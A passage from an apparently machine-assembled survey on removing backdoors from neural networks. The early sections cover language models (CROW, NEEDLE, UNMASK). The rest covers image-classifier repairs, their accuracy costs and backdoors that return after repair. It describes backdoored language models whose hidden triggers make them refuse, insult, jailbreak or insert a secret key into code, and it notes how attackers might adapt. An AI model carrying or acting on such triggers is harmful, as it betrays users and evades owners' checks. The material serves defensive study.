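CROW is the closest counterpart for language models to UNIT, which limits how strongly each neuron in a classifier can respond. CROW trains the model so that its internal state changes only gradually from one layer to the next. Min and colleagues observed that triggers caused abrupt changes between layers in backdoored models, mainly in the early and middle layers, while a clean model stayed stable on the same inputs.

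Let $H_t^{(l)}$ be the internal state for word $t$ after layer $l$. For a text of $T$ words and a model with $N$ layers, the consistency loss is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{(N-1)T}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big).$$

It is zero if every layer leaves the direction of the state unchanged. The defender doesn't have the trigger, so CROW imitates its effect by slightly changing the numbers that represent the words of a clean text:

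$$H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)}=H^{(0)}+\epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{H^{(0)}}L_{\text{cons}}\big),\qquad \epsilon=0.1.$$

This moves each number in the direction that increases the consistency loss. The model then trains on

$$L=L_{\text{language}}+\alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}},$$

where the first part is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word and the second is the consistency loss on the altered input. The repair uses 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes.

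The theory behind CROW resembles that of channel-Lipschitz pruning. If each of 32 layers enlarges a small disturbance by 20%, the disturbance grows by a factor of about 340, compared with about 1.9 if each layer enlarges it by 2%. CROW is meant to keep this growth small, but its loss does not guarantee that, because a layer can change every state only slightly and still react sharply to small differences between inputs.

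Min and colleagues tested five attacks that make a model refuse requests. The table gives averages over the attacks, and helpfulness is again measured on MT-Bench.

| Model | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, CROW | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness, CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 4.7% | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | 90.1% | 63.0% | 7.0% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.3% | 78.4% | 1.7% | 5.2 | 4.5 |

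(The paper prints 92.1% as the first starting ASR, but its individual results average 84.1%.)

These averages include two weaker results, an ASR of 19.6% on the smaller Llama model and 25.0% on the larger. In the first case, raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought ASR below 3%, but in another test, high values of $\alpha$ made the model less helpful.

Other groups have had much less success with CROW. In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison, it left an ASR of 76% to 91%. They used one-tenth of the original learning rate and tested jailbreak backdoors, which the original backdoor tests did not include. Either difference could explain the result. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) found that CROW reduced average ASR to 5.0% on a Gemma model but only to 63.3% on a Qwen model. Min and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about CROW could try to make the trigger's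 effect smoother, but they did not test this.

### What knowing the trigger makes possible

Kim and colleagues' own repair, NEEDLE, assumes that the owner has already identified the trigger, perhaps with a separate detection tool. The owner compares the model's average activations when it answers prompts with and without the trigger. The difference gives a backdoor direction $b$ in each layer, and NEEDLE edits the weights, without further training, so that the layer no longer writes in that direction.

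The difficulty is that $b$ overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE therefore finds four refusal directions $R$ and keeps the layer's output along them unchanged. If $W$ is a layer's output matrix and $b$ has length 1, the new matrix is

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2},\qquad u=(I-RR^\top)\,b.$$

Here $u$ is the part of $b$ at right angles to the refusal directions. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and one refusal direction, $(1,0)$. If $b=(0.6,0.8)$ and a column of $W$ is $(2,1)$, the column's backdoor part is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$.

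| Edit | New column | Backdoor part | Refusal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Remove $b$ directly | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| NEEDLE | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects small changes in refusal that earlier edits cause. In a test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised the share of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points for the full method.

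Kim and colleagues compared repairs on six backdoors per model. One baseline, BD-VAX, also plants known backdoors, but uses them to find and suppress suspicious parts of the model. Loss of ability is the relative drop in score on standard tests, so a negative figure means an improvement.

| Repair | Needs the trigger | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Loss of ability, Gemma | Loss of ability, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
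| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The two fine-tuning rows show most directly how much the trigger helps, because they use the same clean examples with and without it. Adding the trigger more than halved the average ASR. ASR fell to 1% or less for the backdoors that produced insults or refusals, but was still 84% to 92% for those that inserted a secret key into code. The training examples were general instructions, so the model may not have learned to ignore the trigger when writing code. NEEDLE used coding prompts for these backdoors and reduced their ASR to 0%. Its advantage may therefore come partly from prior knowledge of which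 task the backdoor affects.

An owner who knows the trigger can also measure ASR and adjust the repair until it works. But the repair targets only that trigger, so any other backdoor may remain unless the removal happens to transfer, as it did in Bouger and colleagues' experiments.

### Finding the trigger in use

UNMASK, a repair for masked diffusion language models, finds the trigger itself, but only once someone uses it. These models start with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fill in several positions at a time. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use this ability to fill in any position to check each word of a prompt. They give it the score

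$$\text{suspicion}=\text{influence}\times\frac{m}{m+c}.$$

Influence is how much the predicted answer changes when the word is blanked out. The model also estimates the word's probability given the rest of the prompt, $c$, and its probability with the whole prompt blanked out, $m$. If $m$ is 0.002 and $c$ is 0.0002, the fraction $m/(m+c)$ is 0.91, because the word fits its context badly. If $c$ is 0.2, the fraction is only 0.01. A trigger should both control the answer and have little connection with the words around it.

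In 40 backdoored models, UNMASK detected 99.3% of the prompts with triggers on average, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It then removes the backdoor by self-distillation. A frozen copy of the model sees a clean prompt $x$, and the student learns to make the same predictions with and without the trigger $t$:

$$L=\sum_j D\big(p^{\text{frozen}}_j(x)\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}_j(x\text{ with }t)\big)+\sum_j D\big(p^{\text{frozen}}_j(x)\,\|\,p^{\text{student}}_j(x)\big).$$

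$D$ measures the difference between two sets of word probabilities at position $j$ of the answer. Elijah, the repair for image generators, combines the same two aims, but training the student here requires only 512 clean prompts, without correct answers.

Average ASR fell from 95% to 1%, and the average quality of answers to clean prompts hardly changed, from 3.57 to 3.56 on a scale of 1 to 5. The largest drop in quality was from 3.76 to 3.38, on the Dream model with a backdoor that inserts chosen content. Backdoors that bypass safety training were the most resistant, with a remaining ASR of 4% to 5%.

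Wang and colleagues also report good detection of multi-word triggers. A trigger based on writing style would probably be harder to detect, because blanking out one word leaves most of the style in place.

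## What repair costs in clean accuracy

MEDIC lowers clean accuracy by 2.3 points on average and UNIT by 2.5. Both methods have a setting that trades accuracy for a lower attack success rate (ASR), so these figures partly reflect the settings their developers chose. The accuracy loss also depends on the clean sample, can be much larger for some classes than for others, and occurs even if the model has no backdoor.

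### The price of a lower attack success rate

Xu and colleagues set MEDIC's temperature so that its accuracy would match that of other repairs, and its 2.3-point loss therefore partly reflects how much accuracy those repairs lost. With UNIT, the owner sets how much accuracy the repair may lose, 2 points by default.

Cheng and colleagues published results for several allowances on the Trojan attack. Comparing these results shows how much clean accuracy is lost with each further reduction in ASR.

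| Change in UNIT's allowance | Accuracy lost | ASR removed | Accuracy lost per point of ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair to 0.1% | 0.8 points | 96.4 points | 0.01 |
| 0.1% to 2% | 1.5 points | 1.4 points | 1.1 |
| 2% to 5% | 4.0 points | 0.8 points | 5.2 |
| 5% to 10% | 4.2 points | 0.3 points | 15 |

The repair provides nearly all its protection with less than one point of accuracy lost, and further protection lowers accuracy steeply. On this attack, stopping at an allowance of 0.1% would have been reasonable, but on Adap-Blend even the default of 2% left an ASR of 15%. An owner who can't measure ASR can't tell which case applies.

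### How overall accuracy can hide a damaged class

Clean accuracy is an average over all classes, so a repair can badly damage one class while the average barely moves. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured how much each class loses. If $A_c$ is the share of clean test images from class $c$ that a model classifies correctly, the class-wise preservation loss is

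$$D_c = \max\big(0,\ A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big).$$

A class that improves has a loss of zero, and its improvement counts as a gain $G_c$. With $w_c$ for the share of test images that belong to class $c$, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta A = \sum_c w_c\,G_c - \sum_c w_c\,D_c.$$

Overall accuracy can hide a loss in one class because it averages over all of them. If one of ten equal-sized classes loses 20 points of accuracy and the rest stay the same, overall accuracy falls by 2 points. With 100 classes, it falls by 0.2 points.

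Overall accuracy can also hide a loss in one class when gains in others offset it. If one of the 100 classes loses 20 points and 40 others gain half a point each, overall accuracy doesn't change, although the model has become much worse at recognising one kind of object.

Song and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar, but with 100 classes) and GTSRB, which has 43 classes of German traffic signs. They planted three backdoors in each, using BadNets, a warp and an input-aware trigger. They then applied fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, ANP, I-BAU and D3, a 2025 method that pushes the weights away from their backdoored values during training. They ran each repair three times, with 5% of the training data as the clean sample.

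Every repair produced several candidate models, for example after different numbers of epochs or with different amounts of pruning. Song and colleagues kept only candidates with an ASR of at most 10% and chose the most accurate of these. They looked at individual classes only after choosing. Because they selected for accuracy, the overall accuracies are close to the best each repair could achieve. An owner without the trigger could not measure ASR and so could not choose a model this way.

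The most striking case is D3 on CIFAR-100 with the input-aware backdoor. In each of the three runs, the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points of accuracy, even though both of the usual measures improved. ASR fell from 86% to 0.05%, and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points.

More than one class lost accuracy. The 20 worst-hit classes lost 11.1 points on average, or about 223 points in total. Overall accuracy still rose by 0.72 points, so the other 80 classes must have gained about 3.7 points on average.

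The next table gives the results for all the repairs on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning and NAD are missing for the input-aware backdoor because neither reduced its ASR to 10%.

| Repair | BadNets: overall change | BadNets: worst class | Warp: overall change | Warp: worst class | Input-aware: overall change | Input-aware: worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.6 | −13.7 | +2.0 | −9.0 | – | – |
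| Fine-Pruning | −0.6 | −16.0 | −1.1 | −15.7 | +5.2 | −9.7 |
| NAD | −9.0 | −30.3 | −3.1 | −19.0 | – | – |
| ANP | −1.9 | −52.0 | +2.2 | −16.7 | +0.2 | −11.3 |
| I-BAU | −4.6 | −29.0 | −1.5 | −24.5 | −0.7 | −29.5 |
| D3 | −7.7 | −29.7 | −7.1 | −25.7 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

The worst class can be an isolated case, so Song and colleagues also report the tail loss, which is the average loss over the worst-hit fifth of the classes. Averaging their printed results over the 16 combinations of attack and repair on each dataset gives these figures:

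| Dataset | Classes | Change in overall accuracy | Tail loss | Loss in the worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| GTSRB | 43 | +0.6 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −1.7 | 11.3 | 22.3 |

Some of these per-class losses are probably due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and any further training makes some classes a little better and others a little worse. If repair changed each class's accuracy at random with a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst of the 100 classes would lose about 7.5 points. Song and colleagues did not apply the same repair to a clean model to measure how much its per-class accuracies would shift. The smallest losses in the CIFAR-100 table may therefore mean little, but random variation of this size cannot explain losses of 25 or 50 points.

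### Which classes lose most

In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the attacker's target class was not the worst-hit class in any run. On GTSRB with the warp, it lost no accuracy under any repair, while other classes lost up to 16 points. Earlier work had found that removing a backdoor can damage the target class in particular, and this happened with ANP, where the 52-point loss on CIFAR-100 was in that class. A likely reason is that some neurons help to recognise both the target class and the trigger, and pruning deletes them.

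Different repairs also damage different classes. For each pair of repairs, Song and colleagues took the fifth of the classes that each repair damaged most, then divided the number of classes in both groups by the number in either. The median was 0.22, which means that two groups of 20 classes would share about seven, compared with four if the groups were random. Some classes seem more fragile than others, but an owner can't look up which ones in advance.

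The pattern persisted with other target classes and networks, though its size varied a lot. Under D3 on CIFAR-100 with BadNets, the tail loss was 18.2 points on ResNet-18 and 4.6 on VGG19, an older type of network. Unequal class sizes don't explain the pattern, since counting every class equally on GTSRB changed the overall result by less than half a point on average. With two clean-label attacks, the damage was mostly small. The worst class lost at most 2.8 points after feature shift tuning, but 13.8 points in one of the two tests of reconstructive neuron pruning.

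The study did not include MEDIC, UNIT or MMAC, which sets its caps to limit the network's confidence. However, UNIT's rule would allow a similar loss. With 500 validation images from CIFAR-10, or about 50 per class, an allowance of 2 points permits ten additional errors. If all ten are in one class, that class's accuracy falls by about 20 points and UNIT still accepts the caps.

Unlike ASR, the accuracy loss in each class can be measured without the trigger, but the owner may have too few images to measure it reliably. An owner with 5% of CIFAR-100 has about 25 images per class, and holding back a fifth of them, as UNIT does, gives only five per class for checking. A 25-point loss in one class would then cause about one additional error, which could easily be chance. An owner who cares about particular classes, such as stop signs, should collect more test images of those.

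### What repair does to a model without a backdoor

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may repair a clean model. Cheng and colleagues applied UNIT to six clean models, and all of them lost accuracy.

| Dataset | Network | Before | After UNIT | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 92.3% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 2.0 |
| GTSRB | Pre-activation ResNet-34 | 97.1% | 95.2% | 1.9 |
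| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet | 74.8% | 73.1% | 1.7 |
| STL-10 | Wide ResNet | 69.8% | 69.5% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileNet | 67.7% | 67.4% | 0.3 |

The clean ResNet-18 lost slightly more accuracy than the backdoored ones did on average. That makes sense because UNIT keeps tightening the activation caps until it reaches the allowed accuracy loss, whether or not there is a backdoor to remove.

MMAC lowers clean accuracy more. Wang and colleagues report that it reduced the accuracy of clean models from 91.4% to 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.9% to 90.1% on GTSRB. The losses were smaller on CIFAR-100 (1.1 points) and Tiny-ImageNet (0.5 points). MMDF, which uses the capped network's prediction only for inputs it flags, lost 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on GTSRB.

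How much accuracy older repairs lose depends heavily on who ran the test. I-BAU lowered a clean CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 2.1 points in Wang and colleagues' experiments and by 6.8 in those of Li and colleagues, who developed the repair that shifts activations back to normal. NAD lowered accuracy by 2.5 points in the first set of experiments and by 0.6 in the second. ANP caused the largest loss, 18.8 points in Li and colleagues' test.

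### Whether to look for a backdoor first

Li and colleagues conclude from these losses that an owner should run a detector first and repair a model only if the detector finds a backdoor. A clean model then keeps its accuracy, and the owner doesn't spend computing time repairing it. Detection can also reduce the accuracy lost in a repair, because it identifies the likely target class. Their own method changes only predictions of this class. On a BadNets model it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while each of the six other repairs they tested lowered it by more than 3.

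Wang and colleagues take the opposite position and apply MMAC to every model. Gao and colleagues call this approach blind backdoor removal. Three researchers worked on both of the opposing papers.

The main argument for repairing every model is that detectors miss backdoors. Many detectors, including Neural Cleanse, reconstruct the trigger, so they must assume something about its form. Wang and colleagues gave Neural Cleanse the correct target class, but repair based on its reconstructed trigger still left an attack success rate of 99.6% for the warp and 63.7% for the faint chessboard pattern. The experiment tested repair, but a method that reconstructs the wrong trigger is also doubtful as a detector.

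Li and colleagues got much better results from the same method, with attack success rates of 1.4% for the warp trigger and 0.6% for a slightly fainter chessboard trigger. They had tuned each competing repair for its best results, which an owner without the trigger cannot do. Their detector caught every backdoor in their main experiments and did not flag the clean CIFAR-10 model. Those experiments used known kinds of trigger, so they don't show how often the detector would miss an unfamiliar one.

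How much a missed backdoor matters is easy to calculate. Suppose a detector finds a share $d$ of the backdoored models, and repair lowers their ASR from $s$ to $r$. The average ASR over all backdoored models is then

$$d\,r + (1-d)\,s.$$

UNIT reduces the average ASR from 98.4% to 3.2%. If only the models flagged by a detector are repaired, and the detector finds 90% of backdoored models, the average ASR is $0.9 \times 3.2 + 0.1 \times 98.4 = 12.7\%$. This is four times the ASR from repairing every model, and about three-quarters of it comes from the unrepaired models that the detector missed. Even with a detector that finds 99%, the average is 4.2%.

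But if one model in 100 has a backdoor, repairing all of them with UNIT lowers the accuracy of the 99 clean models by up to about 3 points each. That loss may not be worth accepting in an app that sorts holiday photographs, but it may be in a car that reads road signs, unless the lower accuracy itself causes accidents. The choice depends on how common backdoors are among the models the owner uses, which nobody in this dispute estimates.

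Even with better detectors, it may not be enough to repair models only after detecting a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) cites a 2022 proof by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that an attacker can, in some cases, plant a cryptographically undetectable backdoor. Repairing only after detection would always leave such a backdoor in place. The paper compares removing backdoors without detecting them to washing one's hands, which removes germs without first finding them.

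### When the clean sample is smaller

Repair can reduce clean accuracy more when the clean sample is smaller. When Cheng and colleagues reduced UNIT's sample from 2,500 images to 50, the average loss of accuracy rose from 2.5 to 6.7 points. The loss can take a different form in other repairs. Li and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with a BadNets backdoor using 1,000 clean images and then 100, or ten per class. Their comparison included ARGD, another repair based on distillation.

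| Repair | Accuracy, 1,000 images | ASR, 1,000 images | Accuracy, 100 images | ASR, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.7% | 91.2% | 95.7% |
| Neural Cleanse | 88.0% | 1.3% | 88.5% | 25.3% |
| I-BAU | 85.0% | 0.9% | 85.4% | 41.8% |
| NAD | 88.1% | 1.9% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| MCR | 87.5% | 14.5% | 86.5% | 80.8% |
| ANP | 86.4% | 4.7% | 64.6% | 1.2% |
| ARGD | 86.9% | 3.7% | 49.5% | 2.3% |
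| Li and colleagues | 90.3% | 1.4% | 90.3% | 1.9% |

With fewer images, ANP and ARGD still removed nearly all of the backdoor, but the models became much less accurate. Models repaired with Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, NAD or MCR stayed within about a point of their earlier accuracy but kept far more of the backdoor, which an owner checking only clean accuracy would not notice. Results for Li and colleagues' own method hardly changed, they think because the method doesn't change the network's weights.

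### When the clean images come from elsewhere

Most experiments take the clean sample from the suspect model's own training data. An owner who downloaded the model may have to use other images. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, kept the sample at 5% of the training set and varied where it came from:

- Seen: clean images the model had trained on.
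- Reserved: images from the same collection that the model had not seen.
- Brightened: images with a change in brightness that was absent from training.
- Synthetic: pictures from an image generator.
- External: photographs from ImageNet, shrunk to the size of CIFAR-10 images.

Wei and colleagues tested seven repairs on seven attacks, running each experiment five times. Under every repair, using images the model had already seen preserved accuracy best, but it sometimes left more of the backdoor, for example when they fine-tuned a model with a blended trigger. They suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored values. That can help remove the backdoor but can also damage what the model has learned.

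The table shows clean accuracy after repairing a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor. The averages cover six repairs, and the last column shows the effect of a correction described below.

| Clean sample | Fine-tuning | ANP | Average | Average with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.7% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| Brightened | 88.2% | 86.9% | 87.7% | 88.7% |
| Synthetic | 86.2% | 88.4% | 87.2% | 88.5% |
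| External | 76.4% | 82.7% | 80.1% | 85.5% |

Across the six repair methods, models repaired with external photographs were on average 8 points less accurate than those repaired with reserved images. For fine-tuning, the gap was 12 points. The attack success rate stayed below 4% in every case, so on this easy backdoor the source of the images affected little besides accuracy. Synthetic images did little harm here, but on Tiny-ImageNet a model repaired with them using a modified form of fine-tuning was only 15% accurate.

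By contrast, Pang and colleagues' distillation with photographs from Tiny-ImageNet barely lowered accuracy but left more of the backdoor in place. The difference may arise because fine-tuning trains the model on the new images' labels, which can pull it away from its old task, whereas distillation uses the suspect model's own answers.

The main results for MEDIC and UNIT were obtained with clean images from the training data, the source that preserved accuracy best in Wei and colleagues' tests. Those tests covered seven repairs and did not include MEDIC or UNIT, but an owner who uses images from another source will probably lose more than 2 or 3 points of accuracy.

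The correction, called Guided Input Calibration, adjusts the images before the repair begins. For each image $x$ with label $y$, it looks for a small change $\epsilon$ that makes the suspect model $f$ more confident in the correct label:

$$\min_{\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f(x+\epsilon),\,y\big), \qquad \|\epsilon\|_\infty \le 0.1.$$

The limit applies to every pixel. The model should then process the changed image more like its training data. On Tiny-ImageNet, this raised accuracy after repair with synthetic images from 15% to 40%, still poor for a network that normally exceeds 50%.

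A correction guided by a backdoored model might recreate part of the trigger in images from the target class, because the trigger would make the model more confident about them. Wei and colleagues limit the size of the change for this reason, and they found no sign of triggers in the corrected images. The attack success rate rose in some tests and fell in others, usually by less than one point.

*Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen and Zeng, 2022) also uses the suspect model as a guide, but for owners who have no suitable images. It reconstructs training-like images from the model with the help of a pretrained image generator. The reconstructed images did not contain the backdoor, even though a backdoored model had guided their reconstruction.

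## Whether the backdoor is gone after repair

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows only that a known trigger rarely works on one repaired model. The same repair may fail on another network or dataset, and the model may retain what it learned about the trigger. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and the results are less reassuring than the ASRs in most repair papers.

### Larger datasets and other networks

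Abad and colleagues reviewed the literature and tested 16 defences on three image collections: handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used five attacks and four networks, one of them a vision transformer. Half of the defences work before or during training, so an owner who has only the finished model can use just the other half.

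The table shows four of the defences, with averages for models trained on data that was 5% poisoned. NAD and I-BAU repair a finished model. Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network during training and then replaces that part. Metasift looks for a clean subset of the poisoned training data. Without a defence, the networks averaged about 75% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 71% on ImageNet-1K.

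| Defence | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ASR, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-1K | ASR, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 61.8% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| I-BAU | 38.6% | 25.9% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3% | 17.9% | 14.4% | 11.0% |
| Metasift | 12.2% | 47.5% | 71.1% | 0.5% |

NAD had the highest accuracy of the four on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy on ImageNet-1K was 0.1%, which is what a network gets on 1,000 equal classes if it gives every image the same answer. Such a network has an ASR of 100% if that answer is the attacker's class and 0% otherwise, which would explain NAD's average of 50%. NAD also left an average ASR of 50% on ImageNet-1K models that had no backdoor. I-BAU's ASR of 4.4% is not a success either, because accuracy on clean images was only 1.7%.

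An owner would at least notice these failures, because accuracy on clean inputs collapses, and would then try other settings for the defence. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably understates what several of the defences can do.

Abad and colleagues repeated a BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. An owner who repairs a model once can measure only clean accuracy, and so may not notice that the backdoor remains. ASR after repair also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and about 51% on the vision transformer.

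Published evaluations rarely cover this range. About 20% of the 183 papers used ImageNet-1K, while more than 73% used handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. Only 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% reported running time. Fewer than half reported clean accuracy, though some of these defences only detect backdoors without changing the model. The five most popular attacks all date from 2021 or earlier. MEDIC and UNIT did better than most on adaptive attacks, but none of MEDIC's nine main attacks or UNIT's 14 involved ImageNet-1K.

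### Newer repairs against two from 2018

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, focused on repairing models after training. They compared 16 methods, including two baselines from 2018, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning. They tested 288 scenarios, combining eight attacks, four networks, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class and drew ten random samples of each size. They ran 122,236 experiments in all.

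They measured ASR, the relative loss of clean accuracy and how far the repaired model falls short on triggered images. If $A$ is clean accuracy before repair and $R$ is accuracy on triggered inputs afterwards, the recovery gap is

$$\frac{A-R}{A}.$$

For a model that was 90% accurate before repair and then classifies 60% of triggered images correctly, the gap is $(90-60)/90$, or 33%.

None of the newer pruning methods improved on the median results of Fine-Pruning. ANP came close, and it consistently beat two later methods designed to improve on it, one of them reconstructive neuron pruning. Among the methods that retrain the weights, only FT-SAM and SAU clearly beat plain fine-tuning, though both lost somewhat more clean accuracy than fine-tuning did. SAU looks for small image changes that fool the original and the repaired model in the same way, then trains the model to resist them. NAD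 performed about as well as fine-tuning, and I-BAU did worse on all three measures.

Some attacks were easier or harder to remove than their reputation suggested. Triggers that vary from image to image were generally easier to remove than fixed ones. All of the better repairs except FT-SAM and SAU gave very uneven results against BadNets, the oldest attack. The recovery gap remained a problem even for those two. Of the papers that Dunnett and colleagues surveyed, only the SAU paper had measured whether the repaired model classified triggered images correctly.

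Neither evaluation included MEDIC or UNIT. The most similar method to UNIT in either one is MMBM, which had a high median ASR in Dunnett and colleagues' tests, although it had worked against most attacks in its developers' own tests. Dunnett and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset and network, and they point out that MMBM's penalty on the size of the bounds is not adjusted for the number of bounds in a network or the usual size of its activations. UNIT's penalty has a similar form, but UNIT keeps adjusting the penalty's strength according to measured accuracy, which should make the starting value less important. It is not known whether this adjustment is enough on unfamiliar networks, and MMBM's result is a good reason to test it.

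### A few triggered images can bring the backdoor back

Even when a repair works, the model may keep much of what it learned about the trigger. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this by training repaired models a little further on data that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label. A model that has lost the backdoor should respond to this training like one that never had it.

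On CIFAR-10, the further training ran for five epochs on 1,000 images. Of these images, five contained the trigger for BadNets, one for blended noise, ten for the invisible input-specific trigger (ISSBA) and two for the Clean Label attack. The table shows results for ResNet-18 models after an attacker had poisoned 5% of their original training data. The second column averages over the four attacks, and the others give ASR after the further training.

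| Repair | Average ASR after repair | BadNets | Blended noise | ISSBA | Clean Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 1.5% | 100.0% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
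| Path-aware minimisation | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| No repair needed (clean model) | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

(BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it. Path-aware minimisation is the remedy described below.)

Before the further training, all of these models would have looked clean even to an owner who had the trigger. Feature shift tuning, an earlier repair by the same group, had the lowest ASR of the five existing methods, but its average ASR rose to 94% after the further training, so a very low ASR did not mean the repair would last.

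Fine-tuning with the real trigger means training on triggered images with their correct labels. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it shows that a repair can last.

The backdoor did not always return so completely. On a larger network, ResNet-50, models repaired with I-BAU reached an ASR of only 18% for BadNets and 24% for Clean Label. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data, the blended-noise backdoor stayed removed after ANP's repair, with an ASR of 0.8%. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, backdoors regained an ASR of between 38% and 100% after each of the three existing repairs that Min and colleagues tested.

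It is less clear how much this helps a real attacker. The attacker must get triggered images into the owner's later training data, which is plausible if the owner keeps updating the model with outside images. But an attacker with that access could also plant a new backdoor. Min and colleagues kept the number of triggered images very small because ten BadNets images instead of five would have considerably raised the ASR of a clean model too. For BadNets, then, the leftover backdoor reduces the number of images the attacker needs by only a handful. The experiment shows more convincingly that something remains in the model than how much extra danger it poses.

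### Too close to the old weights

Min and colleagues explain the return by how near the repaired model stays to the backdoored one. They mixed the weights of the two models in different proportions,

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}} + t\,W_{\text{repaired}},$$

and measured ASR for each mixture. At $t=1$ the mixture is the repaired model, and at $t=0$ it is the backdoored one. With most repairs, ASR had climbed above 20% in mixtures where the backdoored weights made up more than half. After fine-tuning with the real trigger, it stayed low until their share exceeded 80%. Clean accuracy hardly changed along the way for any repair, so a test on clean images can't tell how far a repair has moved the model.

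A made-up model with a single important weight shows why distance could matter. Suppose the backdoor works whenever this weight is above 0.5, and the weight is 1 in the backdoored model. Repair A lowers it to 0.4 and repair B lowers it to −1, so both give an ASR of zero. If later training raises the weight by 0.2, it reaches 0.6 after repair A and the backdoor works again, but after repair B it reaches only −0.8 and the backdoor stays inactive. Mixing the backdoored and repaired weights shows this difference before any further training. The backdoor returns once the backdoored model's share of the mixture exceeds about 17% for repair A and 75% for repair B.

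Their remedy, path-aware minimisation, tries to push the model further away. Like BTI-DBF, it starts by reconstructing a likely trigger and trains on images that carry it, with correct labels, along with ordinary clean images. The difference lies in where it calculates each correction. Let $W_0$ be the backdoored weights and $W$ the current ones. The method first takes a step of length $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, calculates the gradient of the loss $L$ there, and applies it to the current weights:

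$$\tilde W = W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L(\tilde W).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The backdoor is more active at $\tilde W$ than at $W$, so the loss still produces a correction when the model at $W$ already looks clean and ordinary training would have stopped improving.

With triggers reconstructed by the same method, the average attack success rate (ASR) after the further training was 4.6% for path-aware minimisation and 92.1% for BTI-DBF. This supports the explanation, since the main change was to push the model away from the old weights. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% before repair to 92.7%. Results were weaker on Tiny-ImageNet, where ASR after further training was 7.5% on average and 14.3% for ISSBA.

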